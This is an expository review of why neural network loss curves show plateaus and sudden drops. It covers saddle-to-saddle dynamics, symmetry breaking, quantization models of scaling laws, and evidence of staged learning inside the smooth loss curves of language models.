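The claim of a universal curve is false. Networks in the lazy regime learn fastest at the start, and so does a network with a single weight. In the richness experiments, the same architecture produced both steady and stepped curves on the same data. These examples don't contradict the other two claims, because a universal cause has to explain only the plateaus that occur, and a universal law can have solutions with and without a plateau.

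### Small networks inside large ones

Zhang and colleagues make the most detailed case for a shared cause. Their theory covers any layer that adds up the contributions of $H$ similar units:

$$f(x) = g_{\text{out}}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{H} \phi\big(g_{\text{in}}(x);\,u_i\big)\,v_i\Big).$$

Here $u_i$ is the weights inside unit $i$, $v_i$ is its output weights, and $\phi$ is the function each unit computes. The earlier and later layers are $g_{\text{in}}$ and $g_{\text{out}}$. A unit can be a hidden neuron, a filter in a convolutional network or an attention head, so a result about this equation applies to all three.

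As in Fukumizu and Amari's construction, splitting a unit in two or adding a unit with zero weights turns a critical point of a network with $H-1$ units into a critical point of a network with $H$ units. The best solution of a small network is therefore also a critical point of every larger network of the same type. Under mild conditions, it is a saddle point of the larger network, because the extra units could lower the loss further.

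Some relationships between units also survive training. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. Other relationships survive only if $\phi$ has a particular property:

| Property of the unit | Relationship that training preserves |
|---|---|
| None needed | Two units have equal weights |
| Some setting of the inner weights gives zero output for every input | A unit keeps that setting and zero output weights |
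| Doubling the inner weights doubles the output | One unit's weights are a multiple of another's |
| The output is linear in the inner weights | One unit's weights are a weighted sum of the others' |

An invariant manifold is a smooth set of weights that gradient flow never leaves. On each of these manifolds, a smaller network could compute the same function. For example, if one ReLU neuron's input and output weights are $\gamma$ times another's, removing the first neuron and multiplying the second's output weight by $1+\gamma^2$ leaves the function unchanged. The effective width is the number of neurons that remain after all such removals.

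In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, the network starts near a saddle point with effective width $h$ and leaves it along a path close to a manifold with effective width $h+1$. It follows this manifold to a solution for $h+1$ units, which is another saddle point of the full network, and the process repeats. The earlier two-mode network is a small example. If both weights of the second mode are exactly zero, they stay at zero, so the network can learn only the first mode. If they start at 0.001, training stays near the manifold where both are zero during the first drop in the loss, then stalls near the saddle where the network has learned only the first mode.

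Zhang and colleagues prove that these critical points and manifolds exist for any training data. Their explanation of why training follows this route is partly heuristic, and they work it out only for two-layer networks whose units are linear or quadratic in their inner weights.

### Different reasons for learning one step at a time

Training stays near a low-width manifold only if one part of the network grows much faster than the rest. In linear networks, that part is a direction shared by all the neurons. Suppose the weights start at random with size $\varepsilon$, and the two largest singular values of the input-output matrix $C$ are $s_1$ and $s_2$. When the weights along the strongest direction reach a size of order 1, all the other components are still at most of order

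$$\varepsilon^{\,1 - s_2/s_1}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $s_2$ half as large as $s_1$, this is about 0.03, as in the two-mode example. If $s_2$ is 90% of $s_1$, it is about 0.5, so the second direction is only slightly behind the first and the network does not stay near the manifold.

When a unit is quadratic in its inner weights, single units separate instead. The simplest version of their growth is $dv/dt = v^2$, the order-3 case from earlier. When a unit that starts at 0.001 reaches 1, another that starts 20% smaller, at 0.0008, is still at 0.004. Linear self-attention, which leaves out the softmax function of ordinary attention, behaves this way because each head multiplies its own key and query weights, so one head grows while the others stay close to zero.

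The loss curves of the two types look alike, but the learned features are arranged differently. A linear network spreads each new component over all its neurons, while a quadratic one puts it in a single unit, which makes the network easier to prune. The two types should also respond differently to changes in width and data:

| Change | Linear network | Linear self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| Add more units | Little effect | Shorter plateaus |
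| Make the task's singular values more similar | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |
| Make them all equal | Only the first plateau remains | Later plateaus remain |

Simulations with three singular values confirmed all of these predictions. Width matters for attention because the largest random starting values tend to be closer together when there are more of them. Suppose the starting sizes are evenly spaced up to 0.001. With five units, the two largest start at 0.001 and 0.0008, and under the simple equation they reach size 1 about 250 time units apart. With 50 units, the second largest starts at 0.00098, and they reach size 1 about 20 time units apart.

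These results support the theory because it predicts that width matters in one architecture and not in the other, which a vague account of stages would not. They also make a universal cause harder to state, because the steps come from differences in the data in linear networks and from differences in the random starting weights in linear self-attention. The two architectures share the nested saddle points and the manifolds between those points.

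### Where the shared mechanism fails

Zhang and colleagues give two conditions for saddle-to-saddle dynamics. The path out of a saddle must stay close to a manifold with only a few more effective units, and training must start close to a manifold with fewer effective units than the task needs.

Two-layer tanh networks can fail the condition on the escape path. Near zero, tanh is almost linear, so small weights first line up in one direction, as they do in a linear network. In a linear network, neurons with proportional weights act as a single neuron and stay proportional. This does not hold for tanh neurons, because doubling the weights does not double the output. For example, when the weighted sum doubles from 1 to 2, the output rises only from 0.76 to 0.96. The neurons' weights therefore become less proportional as they grow, and nothing guides the network towards the one-neuron saddle.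 In simulations, the loss of tanh and sine networks had a first abrupt drop, but the theory could not predict what followed.

Tanh-like networks can have a second plateau for another reason. The wide networks studied by Chen and colleagues stall after learning the linear part of the target. This differs from the solution of a network with one ordinary tanh neuron. Similar loss curves can therefore have different causes, even among two-layer networks with small initial weights.

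Changing the activation function, for example to $z\tanh z$, can restore the mechanism. The lowest-order term of this function near zero is quadratic, so one unit grows ahead of the others. In simulation, the network learned one unit, stalled, and then learned another.

Large random weights fail the condition on the starting point because they are almost never near a low-width manifold. When one unit can solve the task, training may plateau while the network leaves the saddle at zero, but there are no further saddles on the way to the solution. This is the case for a linear network with a single input or output, which needs only one effective neuron, and for linear self-attention with its key and query weights merged into one matrix, which needs only one head.

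### A plateau without a nearby saddle at the start

Training can reach a saddle point even when it starts far from one. Zhang and colleagues initialized linear networks with large, low-rank weights plus a small random perturbation, so that they started near a manifold but far from any saddle. The loss fell exponentially at first, then went through plateaus and sigmoid-shaped drops.

The network with two modes shows the same behaviour if the weights of the first mode start at 2 and those of the second at 0.001. The product for the first mode then starts at 4 instead of its target of 1, so the loss is large and falls at once. By $t = 1$, the loss is down to about 3% of its starting value, and it stays there until the second mode appears at about $t = 13$, the same time as when all the weights start small. Small weights along the directions the network has yet to learn are therefore enough to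 cause a plateau, however large the other weights are.

If the low-rank starting weights have as many effective units as the task needs, the loss falls exponentially with no plateau, but the network still ends at the low-rank solution typical of feature learning. A loss that falls exponentially from the start is therefore not proof of lazy training.

With ordinary random weights, there is no sharp boundary. As Zhang and colleagues increased the initialisation scale, training passed farther from each saddle and the plateaus became shorter. At intermediate scales, the network still learned simpler solutions first, but the plateaus were less distinct. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the strength of feature learning depends on how close the initial weights are to the manifolds with low effective width.

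### Real images and deeper networks

The same theory explains some differences between real tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained two-layer linear and ReLU networks to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits, with 1,000 hidden units and initial weights of about one millionth. The loss dropped twice, each time as another singular value of the first layer grew. The plateau between the drops was longer for digits that are hard to tell apart. In the linear network, the singular value that controls this plateau was 5.21 for 0 and 8 and 1.38 for 3 and 5, so the plateau should be almost four times as long for the harder pair. However, practical networks start with much larger weights, and these tasks had only two outputs, so the loss of a linear network could drop at most twice.

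The critical points and manifolds exist at any depth, but the analysis of how training moves between them covers only two-layer networks. In simulations of deeper networks, including linear, ReLU and convolutional networks and a linear transformer, training also stalled with one effective unit in the first layer before it reached a solution with two. The tasks were small and designed to need two units. For larger networks, it is not known which layers add a unit at each drop in the loss, or whether several layers add one at once.

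A network with shortcuts could also add whole layers. Four-layer linear and ReLU networks trained much like three-layer networks when a shortcut skipped one layer, and much like two-layer networks when it skipped two. The skipped layers could stay near zero while the others grew. The shortcuts shortened the plateaus but did not eliminate them, which fits the earlier result that the number of small layers in the signal's path determines the escape time.

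If the known critical points were the only ones, the network at every plateau would be computing something a narrower network could compute. Zhang and colleagues leave this question open because particular datasets might create additional critical points or manifolds. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) calls an invariant manifold structural if it exists for every dataset and every analytic loss function. Other invariant manifolds depend on the data. For example, the target in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (2026) does not change when the signs of its inputs are flipped or its irrelevant inputs are swapped. If the distribution of neurons ever has the same symmetry, gradient flow on the whole population preserves it.

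The single neuron studied by Ben Arous and colleagues gives a simpler example. If its weight vector starts exactly perpendicular to the target direction and the information exponent is at least 2, the average gradient never turns it towards the target. The perpendicular weight vectors therefore form an invariant set, which comes from the target and the Gaussian inputs. The resulting plateau shows that not all plateaus come from small networks embedded in large ones, since the neuron's weight vector always has length 1 and the plateau therefore does not correspond to the solution of a smaller network.

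### Jumps between symmetry groups

*Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) offers a broader hypothesis, that learning consists mainly of jumps between states with more symmetry and states with less. A parameter symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's function the same, such as swapping two hidden neurons. The weights are in a symmetric state if the change also leaves the weights themselves the same, which for a swap means that the two neurons are identical.

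This idea covers the equal-unit manifolds of Zhang and colleagues as well as other symmetries. For example, multiplying an attention head's query matrix by an invertible matrix, and its key matrix by the inverse, leaves the attention scores unchanged. Here, the symmetric states are those in which the matrices have low rank. The hypothesis also allows jumps back to more symmetry, for instance when weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, makes neurons merge late in training.

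To test the hypothesis, Ziyin and colleagues trained a small network from tiny weights to imitate another network. They measured symmetry breaking by the squared distance of the weights from the nearest symmetric state,

$$\Delta = \|\theta - P\theta\|^2,$$

where $P$ projects the weights onto the symmetric states. Pairs of neurons crossed a threshold, set between 0.05 and 0.2 in their experiments, at about the times when the loss fell quickly.

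The timing does not show that symmetry breaking caused the drops, because $\Delta$ depends on the magnitude of the weights. For a pair of neurons, $\Delta$ is half the squared distance between their weight vectors. Two perpendicular vectors of length 0.01 have a $\Delta$ of only 0.0001, so they count as nearly symmetric despite their different directions. If they grow to a length of about 0.3 without turning, $\Delta$ reaches 0.1 and the symmetry counts as broken. Any growth stage could therefore produce the observed match, so the experiment cannot distinguish a growth stage from the selection stage.

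Symmetry alone also can't explain when a plateau occurs. A linear network has the same symmetries whether its initial weights are large or small, but it has a plateau only in some cases. The tanh networks have permutation symmetry but don't reliably move from saddle to saddle. A plateau can also occur without parameter symmetry. The single neuron with target function $t^3 - 3t$ has a long plateau, even though any change to its weight vector changes its function. Ziyin and colleagues note that symmetry may be neither sufficient nor necessary for all the behaviour they discuss. Zhang and colleagues see their theory as supporting the hypothesis, with conditions on when it applies.

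*Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) points out that a network can leave a symmetric state quickly if the state is a saddle, where small disturbances grow, but can take prohibitively long if the state is stable. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026) argues that noise from random batches can attract the weights to symmetric subspaces and trap them there. This trapping might help explain why a higher learning rate lengthened the plateau in Sahasrabudhe's selector task, but the experiments did not measure symmetry.

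A better test would remove the symmetries, for example by adding fixed random values to parts of the network, and see whether the plateau disappears. Ziyin and colleagues removed the symmetries of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and found that its representations of images in the same class no longer became nearly identical. That result describes the trained network, not the length of a plateau. *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) proposes universal relations between activations, gradients and weights, but these also mainly describe layers at the end of training.

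### One law for many networks

In physics, universality often means that very different systems obey the same law near a transition. Simon and colleagues use this comparison when they argue for a theory of deep learning. Their examples of universal phenomena are inductive biases and representations that many models share. They list small initialisation separately, among the limits that make the mathematics easier. They also expect a theory of large practical networks to fail in many small or handcrafted cases. If they are right, counterexamples from toy networks matter less, but so does supporting evidence from them, and much of the evidence for two-stage training comes from small networks.

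The escape law in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* is the clearest example of a universal law for plateaus. As described earlier, the number $r$ of layers with small weights determines how the time to leave the first saddle depends on the initialisation scale. This time is inversely proportional to the signal $\Gamma = \|\mathbb{E}[yx]\|$, which measures the linear correlation between inputs and targets. Width, total depth and the choice of smooth activation function affect only the constant of proportionality. Rawal and DeWeese tested the law for $r$ from 1 to 6. For each $r$, they fitted the constant at one initialisation scale and predicted the escape times at the others, which closely matched simulations from 12 random starts.

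The law works for different activation functions because they are all approximately linear for small inputs. For a linear function $\sigma$, the quantity $z\sigma'(z) - \sigma(z)$ is zero, which keeps the sizes of neighbouring layers in balance. For tanh, its magnitude is less than 1% of the output at $z = 0.1$ but about 45% at $z = 1$. Networks that behave alike during the first escape can therefore behave differently afterwards, as the tanh simulations show.

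If a target contains several features, their contributions to $\Gamma$ add like vectors, and the law does not apply if they cancel. If they don't cancel, a network with one output leaves the saddle only once, with the features combined in proportions fixed by the target and the data. The first escape then follows a universal law but does not separate the features into stages.

van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, look for a law that covers more of training. They split a network into an encoder, which turns an input into a hidden representation, and a decoder, which turns that representation into an output. They then consider only two training examples with similar representations, so that both parts are approximately linear near them. The main assumption is that a large enough network can change these two linear maps freely. Training then acts on the maps as if they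 were the layers of a two-layer linear network, each with its own learning rate.

Van Rossem and Saxe also assume that the difference between the two hidden representations changes in length but does not rotate. This leaves equations for three numbers: the distance between the representations, the distance between the outputs, and a measure of how well the output difference matches the target difference. The architecture affects these equations only through two learning rates, which they fit to each network.

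With these two constants, the equations closely matched a 20-layer network trained on two examples, as well as versions with other connections and activation functions. Small initial weights produced a plateau, larger ones made the loss decay exponentially from the start, and very large ones made the approximation inaccurate. The loss during the plateau equals that of a network that gives the average answer for both examples, which the network can learn before it can tell the examples apart.

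The equations also predict the final representations. With small initial weights, the squared distance between two representations ends up proportional to

$$\|x_2 - x_1\| \times \|y_2 - y_1\|,$$

the distance between the inputs times the distance between their targets. Examples with the same target should therefore merge. On the XOR task, where the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, a 20-layer network merged both pairs of examples with equal answers. A two-layer network merged only one pair, so the law failed when the network was too simple to change its maps freely.

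The theory was also accurate only in the second half of the 20-layer network, because representations in earlier layers start too far apart. On handwritten digits, two examples followed the predicted curves only roughly. The predicted distances among 100 digits correlated at 0.70 with the measured ones, or 0.51 without pairs from the same class. Van Rossem and Saxe see no clear way to extend the equations to larger datasets, where many examples affect one another.

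The fitted learning rates may also hide differences between architectures. The equations describe a two-layer linear network, so a network with three or more small layers that follows the escape law would need different fitted rates for each initialisation scale. The theory also assumes that the hidden difference does not rotate, so it can describe growth but not how hidden features acquire their directions. The fits are good evidence that different networks can share a growth curve, but little evidence for a universal selection stage.

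### The analogy with crystal growth

The loosest argument for universality compares training with crystal growth. In a solution, small clusters of ions form and dissolve until one is large enough to survive. It then grows quickly, and the solid slowly rearranges itself. In the analogy, weak features form first, training amplifies the most useful ones, and redundant ones later disappear. The first two steps are supposed to be universal, while the third is common but does not always occur.

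The comparison rests on similar equations, since both systems move downhill on an uneven landscape while noise perturbs them. The learning rate divided by the batch size corresponds to temperature. But a system at temperature $T$ crosses a barrier of height $\Delta F$ at a rate of about $e^{-\Delta F/T}$, and the simplest plateaus have no barrier. The two-weight network leaves its saddle under gradient flow, which has no noise and never increases the loss.

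Crossing a barrier and leaving a saddle have different waiting times. If the barrier's height is ten times the temperature, halving the temperature makes the wait to cross it about 22,000 times longer. If noise triggers the escape at a constant rate, some runs should escape almost immediately. Barak and colleagues never saw this on sparse parity, and their results look more like gradual progress than waiting for a random fluctuation.

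Some plateaus may still resemble the formation of a crystal seed. Fukumizu and Amari described lines of local minima along which noise can carry a network to an exit, and a network in a stable symmetric state could also need a large disturbance to escape. The analogy doesn't predict which networks will behave this way. It can also be used to explain opposite results after the fact, because more heat helps a system cross barriers but also destroys newly formed seeds. To make it a testable theory, researchers would need to measure a barrier before the loss drops and calculate the waiting time from it.

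### What is left of universality

Plateaus also do not all have the same cause. Earlier experiments showed that a network can stall because large weights have to turn, because the first signal is weak, or because its later layers hardly change. Evidence supports the mechanism proposed by Zhang and colleagues for several kinds of two-layer networks, provided they start near a low-width manifold and leave each saddle close to another such manifold. The mechanism may also explain why gradient descent behaves like Alternating Gradient Flows in many of these networks.

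A universal law is well supported for the first escape from small weights when the target is linearly correlated with the inputs. Beyond this case, the common equations describe pairs of examples better than whole datasets.

It is still an open question whether the two-stage pattern has a common cause in deep networks trained on realistic tasks, and whether one law describes the whole of training. Researchers could test for a common cause directly by taking a network from the middle of a plateau and trying to remove units from each layer without changing what the network computes. If Zhang and colleagues' account applies, a much narrower network should be able to compute the same function, and the next drop in loss should add only a few effective units. The test should also include a network with equally small weights but no plateau, because many trained networks can lose units without much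 harm.

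## Why do the loss curves of large language models look smooth?

A language model learns to predict the next token of a text. At the start of training it gives every token about the same probability, so its loss is close to the logarithm of the vocabulary size, or about 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The loss falls quickly at first, then more and more slowly, usually with no visible plateau.

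One explanation is that the model learns many separate skills, each with its own plateau and drop. We don't see the individual plateaus and drops because the loss is an average over all the skills.

The other explanation is that standard training doesn't meet the conditions for plateaus. The initial weights are not tiny, Adam takes sizeable steps even where gradients are small, and some tokens are far more common than others. A model can also learn the overall token frequencies by changing little more than its last layer, which resembles training the earlier single-weight network, where there is no plateau.

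The two explanations can both be partly right, since a model might learn some skills in stages and others smoothly.

### How many drops make a smooth curve

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) worked out the averaging argument. They assume that knowledge comes in pieces, called quanta, each of which a network either has or has not learned. The network learns the most useful quanta first, and the share of examples that need the $k$-th quantum follows a power law, $p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$.

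If every quantum improves the loss by the same amount on the examples that need it, the loss still to be removed after $n$ quanta is proportional to

$$\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\propto\; n^{-\alpha}.$$

Suppose also that the time to learn a quantum is proportional to $1/p_k$. After $t$ steps, the network has learned roughly $t^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ quanta, and the remaining loss is proportional to $t^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes.

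To test the idea, Michaud and colleagues combined 500 versions of the sparse parity task. One group of input bits specifies which version to solve, and the answer depends on three of the 100 remaining bits. The versions' frequencies follow a power law with $\alpha = 0.4$. In networks with one hidden layer, the loss on each version stayed flat and then dropped. These drops happened at different times, while the average loss fell smoothly.

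The quantisation model doesn't derive the learning times from the training of a network. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, filled this gap with a model that gives each skill its own pair of weights, $a_k$ and $b_k$. The product $r_k = a_kb_k$ is the strength of the skill, which has to grow to 1. With a learning rate of 1,

$$r_k(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (1/r_0 - 1)\,e^{-2p_kt}}.$$

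This is the two-weight network from earlier, with its learning speed multiplied by $p_k$ because only a fraction $p_k$ of the examples train the skill. The waiting time is therefore proportional to $1/p_k$, which matches the assumption in the quantisation model.

A real network must also learn how to compute each skill, whereas the model has the right functions built in. Nam and colleagues represented this extra work by a single constant, which slows learning 22-fold. They fitted it to a two-layer network trained on one parity task, then used it to predict accurately when each of five tasks would emerge in a network trained on all of them. In a transformer trained with $\alpha = 0.9$, the $k$th skill emerged after a time proportional to $k^{1.9}$, so the fifth skill took about 21 times as long as the first.

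The network took longer than the model to finish learning each skill. Nam and colleagues attribute this to the network using several neurons per skill, each with its own sigmoid. The model has no selection stage because its functions are built in, so its success supports claim (a) for individual skills but not claim (b).

### A worked example

Let $\alpha = 1$, so that $p_k$ is proportional to $1/k^2$, and let every skill start at a strength of $10^{-6}$. We measure time so that the first skill reaches half its final strength at $t = 1$. The second then gets halfway at $t = 4$, the third at $t = 9$, and the $k$-th at $t = k^2$. The total loss is the sum of $p_k(1-r_k)^2$ over infinitely many skills:

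| Time | Skills at least half learned | Loss, as a share of its starting value | Power law $0.584/\sqrt t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 99.9% | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | 54% | 58% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 41% |
| 10 | 3 | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| 100 | 10 | 5.84% | 5.84% |
| 1,000 | 31 | 1.85% | 1.85% |

The first steps are still visible. Between $t = 1.3$ and $t = 3$, for example, the loss stays close to 39%. Later the steps merge, because rare skills also take longer to rise. The $k$-th skill takes about $0.32k^2$ units of time to go from 10% to 90%, but the gap before the next skill is only $2k+1$ units. From the seventh skill on, each rise lasts longer than the gap.

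Language models seem to have a much smaller $\alpha$, which would make the curve smoother still. With $\alpha = 0.083$, a value Michaud and colleagues estimated from how the loss depends on model size, the first skill accounts for only 8% of the total loss, and the rises overlap from the fourth skill onward.

However, the power law doesn't depend on the plateaus. If each skill had one weight instead of two, its loss would fall as $e^{-2p_kt}$, fastest at the start. The total loss would still be proportional to $1/\sqrt t$ at late times, though about a quarter as large. We therefore can't tell from a power-law loss curve whether it hides thousands of plateaus or none.

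### Looking for the parts in language models

Michaud and colleagues also examined the loss on about 10 million individual tokens, using Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters. The loss on some tokens dropped sharply at a particular model size, but on most it fell at several sizes, which they interpret as a sign that several quanta help predict the same token.

These curves compare finished models of different sizes, so they don't show plateaus during training. Each size also had only one run, and Michaud and colleagues note that some of the sharp drops could be noise.

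Michaud and colleagues then grouped 10,000 tokens by whether training on them would push the smallest model's weights in similar directions. Many groups had a clear common theme, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes roughly followed a power law with an exponent of −1.24, while the theory predicts −1.08. Since they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, this agreement is only a weak test of the theory.

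The theory's predictions about training time are less accurate. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that the quantisation model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with the number of training steps. The paper's alternative, the Domino model, in which finishing one skill can set off the next, gives the same exponent for training steps as for model size. This seems closer to published results, although neither model fully describes them. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses the quantisation model to derive a scaling law for training repeatedly on limited text.

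*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) gives more direct evidence about what happens during a training run. It splits each example's change in loss into contributions from movement along different directions in weight space, then groups examples whose contributions follow similar curves. In one group, the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The group's loss fell smoothly, but the contribution from one direction changed suddenly.

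Movement along the same direction affected some groups in opposite ways. For instance, the loss improved on noun phrases that rename another noun but got worse on similar-looking phrases, such as list items. Effects can therefore cancel even within the loss on a single example, so separating the loss by example is not always enough. But a direction's contribution to the loss is not itself a loss, and a sudden change in it could reflect a change in the direction of training rather than a skill emerging after a plateau.

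### Stages inside a smooth run

Small language models do learn in a recognisable order. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post about a 2024 paper by Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, describes a two-layer transformer with three million parameters and no MLPs. The model first learned bigrams, meaning which token tends to follow which. It then learned longer common sequences and began to use token positions.

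An induction circuit formed next, similar to the one Singh and colleagues studied. If "A B" occurred earlier and "A" appears again, the circuit predicts "B". Its previous-token heads developed first, followed by its induction heads, which use the output of the previous-token heads to find the earlier match.

Hoogland and colleagues found the boundaries between stages by tracking the local learning coefficient, an estimate of how broad the low-loss region around the current weights is. The boundaries matched separate measurements of what the model could do and how its heads behaved. However, the theory behind the coefficient assumes that the network is at a critical point, and this one was not. According to the post, the loss has no series of plateaus and the gradients never come close to zero.

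That observation favours the second explanation for the model as a whole. The post's working hypothesis is closer to the first explanation: the model may be at a critical point for part of its data. The gradient on those examples could then be near zero while the rest of the data keep the total gradient large.

In larger models, too, much of the early fall in loss comes from simple statistics. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) compared the predictions of two Pythia models, of 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, to the frequencies of single tokens and bigrams. Early in training, the predictions approached both sets of frequencies, and the loss approached the lowest values possible with those statistics alone. Most of the features they tracked began to form only around step 1,000 of 143,000. In the larger model, previous-token features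 appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between 10,000 and 100,000.

### Rank and the shape of representations

Other studies measure how many directions a network uses. *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem for transformers with diagonal attention matrices and very small initial weights, in which only the attention weights train. As in two-layer linear networks, the plateaus lengthen with the logarithm of one over the initialisation scale. At each drop in the loss, the rank of one attention matrix rises by at most one.

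Boix-Adserà and colleagues then trained ordinary vision transformers on images and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, using Adam. They measured the stable rank of the change in the attention matrices since the start of training. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared one. It rose gradually, and the final change had a low rank compared with the initial matrices. In a six-layer vision transformer, smaller initial weights made the pattern clearer, as the theory predicts.

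This doesn't show that the practical models had hidden plateaus. For example, a network might have one layer of weights and two inputs, one with ten times the variance of the other, with both target weights equal to 1. Early in training, the weight on the lower-variance input has grown a tenth as much as the other, so the change in the weights has a stable rank of 1.01. The stable rank rises to 2 by the end of training, but both weights approach their targets exponentially, with no plateau.

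Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, studied activations instead of weights. They ran 15,000 text sequences through saved versions of Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion. For each version, they took the final layer's vector at the last token of every sequence and measured the variance of these vectors along each main direction. If $q_i$ is the share of variance along direction $i$, the effective rank is

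$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\Big).$$

This is 100 when 100 directions are equally strong, but only about 2.2 when one direction holds 90% of the variance and the other 99 share the rest equally.

The effective rank fell sharply while the learning rate was warming up, then grew two- to threefold, and later shrank again. The model's predictions matched the frequencies of short token sequences best near the end of the growth phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mostly while the rank was shrinking again. The loss fell almost steadily throughout.

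The early collapse resembles the one that Gopalani and Hu saw on the plateaus of small transformers, but here it happened while the loss was falling. The shape of the representations can therefore change greatly without a plateau. Li and colleagues could reproduce all three phases in a simple linear classifier when some classes were much more common than others and there were fewer feature dimensions than classes. Effective rank also doesn't measure whether the directions suit the task, so these phases are not the same as the selection and growth stages.

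### Do directions settle before magnitudes grow?

Ge and colleagues tracked individual features with a crosscoder, a method that describes activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. They fitted one dictionary to 32 saved versions of a model at once. Each feature keeps its identity across versions but has a separate vector in each, so its direction and magnitude can change independently.

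In the 160-million-parameter model, most features turned sharply around step 1,000, to directions nearly perpendicular to their earlier ones, and then rotated slowly for the rest of training. Many reached their peak magnitude well after the sharp turn. This order is consistent with selection before growth, although the features were still rotating as they grew.

The sharp turn is harder to interpret. Most of these features had very small magnitudes before step 1,000, and the direction of a tiny vector fitted to noisy data may mean little. The saved versions near the turn are also hundreds of steps apart, so they can't show which changed first within that interval.

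*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to the readout, the last matrix, which turns hidden vectors into token scores. In Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, several kinds of change, including changes in the magnitude and direction of the readout's features, were concentrated in the same short period, between steps 512 and about 1,600, with no clear selection stage beforehand. In OLMo-2-7B, the corresponding period did not stand out clearly from chance.

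The same study found another kind of hidden progress in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. By step 512, a linear probe could classify the subject of a simple sentence as singular or plural almost perfectly, but the model's accuracy at choosing between verb forms such as "is" and "are" was still at chance. This looks like one of the three possible causes of a drop discussed earlier, the readout catching up with the features, but here it affects one skill while the overall loss falls smoothly.

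He and colleagues then trained models with 31 million parameters that differed only in the readout's learning rate. When this rate was four times higher, the typical readout feature peaked at step 32 instead of 64, and the model's outputs caught up with its hidden states sooner. Early in training, this model's validation loss was 1.20 lower than the standard run's, but the final losses of all the runs differed by at most 0.06.

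A third approach measures which directions the loss is sensitive to. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) trained probes for 12 concepts, such as parts of speech, on 19 saved versions of two Pythia models. It then measured how strongly the loss gradient was concentrated in the directions each probe used, and compared this with the same measurement for a control probe trained on random labels.

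This concentration first peaked before the probe's steepest improvement for 11 of the 12 concepts in the 410-million-parameter model and 9 in the 1-billion-parameter model. But when Wang and colleagues instead used the point where half of the total concentration had accumulated, it came before the steepest improvement for only 4 concepts in each model. About 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak. These results suggest that the loss often acts on a concept's directions early and then again later, which doesn't fit a single selection stage followed by a single growth stage.

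Features can also change after a model's accuracy on a task has levelled off. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found that Pythia features that detected particular tokens continued to give way to more abstract ones, such as a detector for nouns formed from verbs.

### How to tell the explanations apart

A good fit to the total loss can't settle the question, because a sum of sigmoids can match almost any smooth falling curve if the size and timing of each sigmoid can be chosen freely. For example, $e^{-t}$ has no plateau, but a staircase of 100 sudden steps can stay within half a percentage point of it. Each step represents a skill worth 1% of the loss, which the network learns suddenly when the curve is halfway through the corresponding 1% drop.

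Researchers therefore have to define skills in advance and measure the loss on each one separately. Each skill's loss should stay flat and then fall faster if averaging hides the plateaus, but fall fastest at the start if there are no plateaus. Showing that rare skills take longer to learn isn't enough, because this would also be true if each skill's loss decayed exponentially. Nam and colleagues' experiment is a good model for such a test, since they fitted one constant to a single skill and predicted the others.

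Changing the initial weights would further help distinguish the explanations. In the worked example, a smaller starting strength lengthens every wait, but the late part of the total loss is still a smooth power law. If the curves are smooth because standard training doesn't meet the conditions for plateaus, smaller initial weights should instead make steps appear in the total loss. Only steps after the first drop would be informative, because any network with tiny weights can have an initial plateau.

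Transformers trained on single algorithmic tasks have plateaus, so the architecture doesn't rule them out, and a mixture of many such tasks could hide them. But a vision transformer trained on ordinary photographs went through several plateaus when its richness parameter was large, which suggests that the usual settings can also remove plateaus from the total loss.

Even a clear plateau on one skill would not be enough to tell us its cause. Induction heads need previous-token heads, so the loss on repeated text could stay flat until those form, whatever the size of the weights. Experimenters could test this by supplying the previous-token heads from the start, as Singh and colleagues did in their small transformer.

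The many tokens whose loss falls gradually are the hardest cases for the theory. Michaud and colleagues can explain each one by assuming that several quanta contribute to it, but they acknowledge that it may be simpler to treat the underlying process as smooth. Unless someone can identify those quanta independently, no gradual curve could be evidence against the theory.

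## Are grokking and other two-phase patterns the same phenomenon?

Several other training patterns are also called "two-phase". They differ from the plateau-then-drop pattern in three ways: what stays flat, what changes in the meantime, and what ends the first phase. Some can occur in the same run, but they don't all have the same mechanism.

The best-known two-phase pattern is grokking, a late jump in validation performance that Power and colleagues reported in 2022. The training loss falls early, but validation performance stays flat or even gets worse, often for thousands of steps, before it jumps. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) therefore separates grokking from plateaus in training error. An explanation of grokking has to show why a network that already gets its training examples right still fails on new ones.

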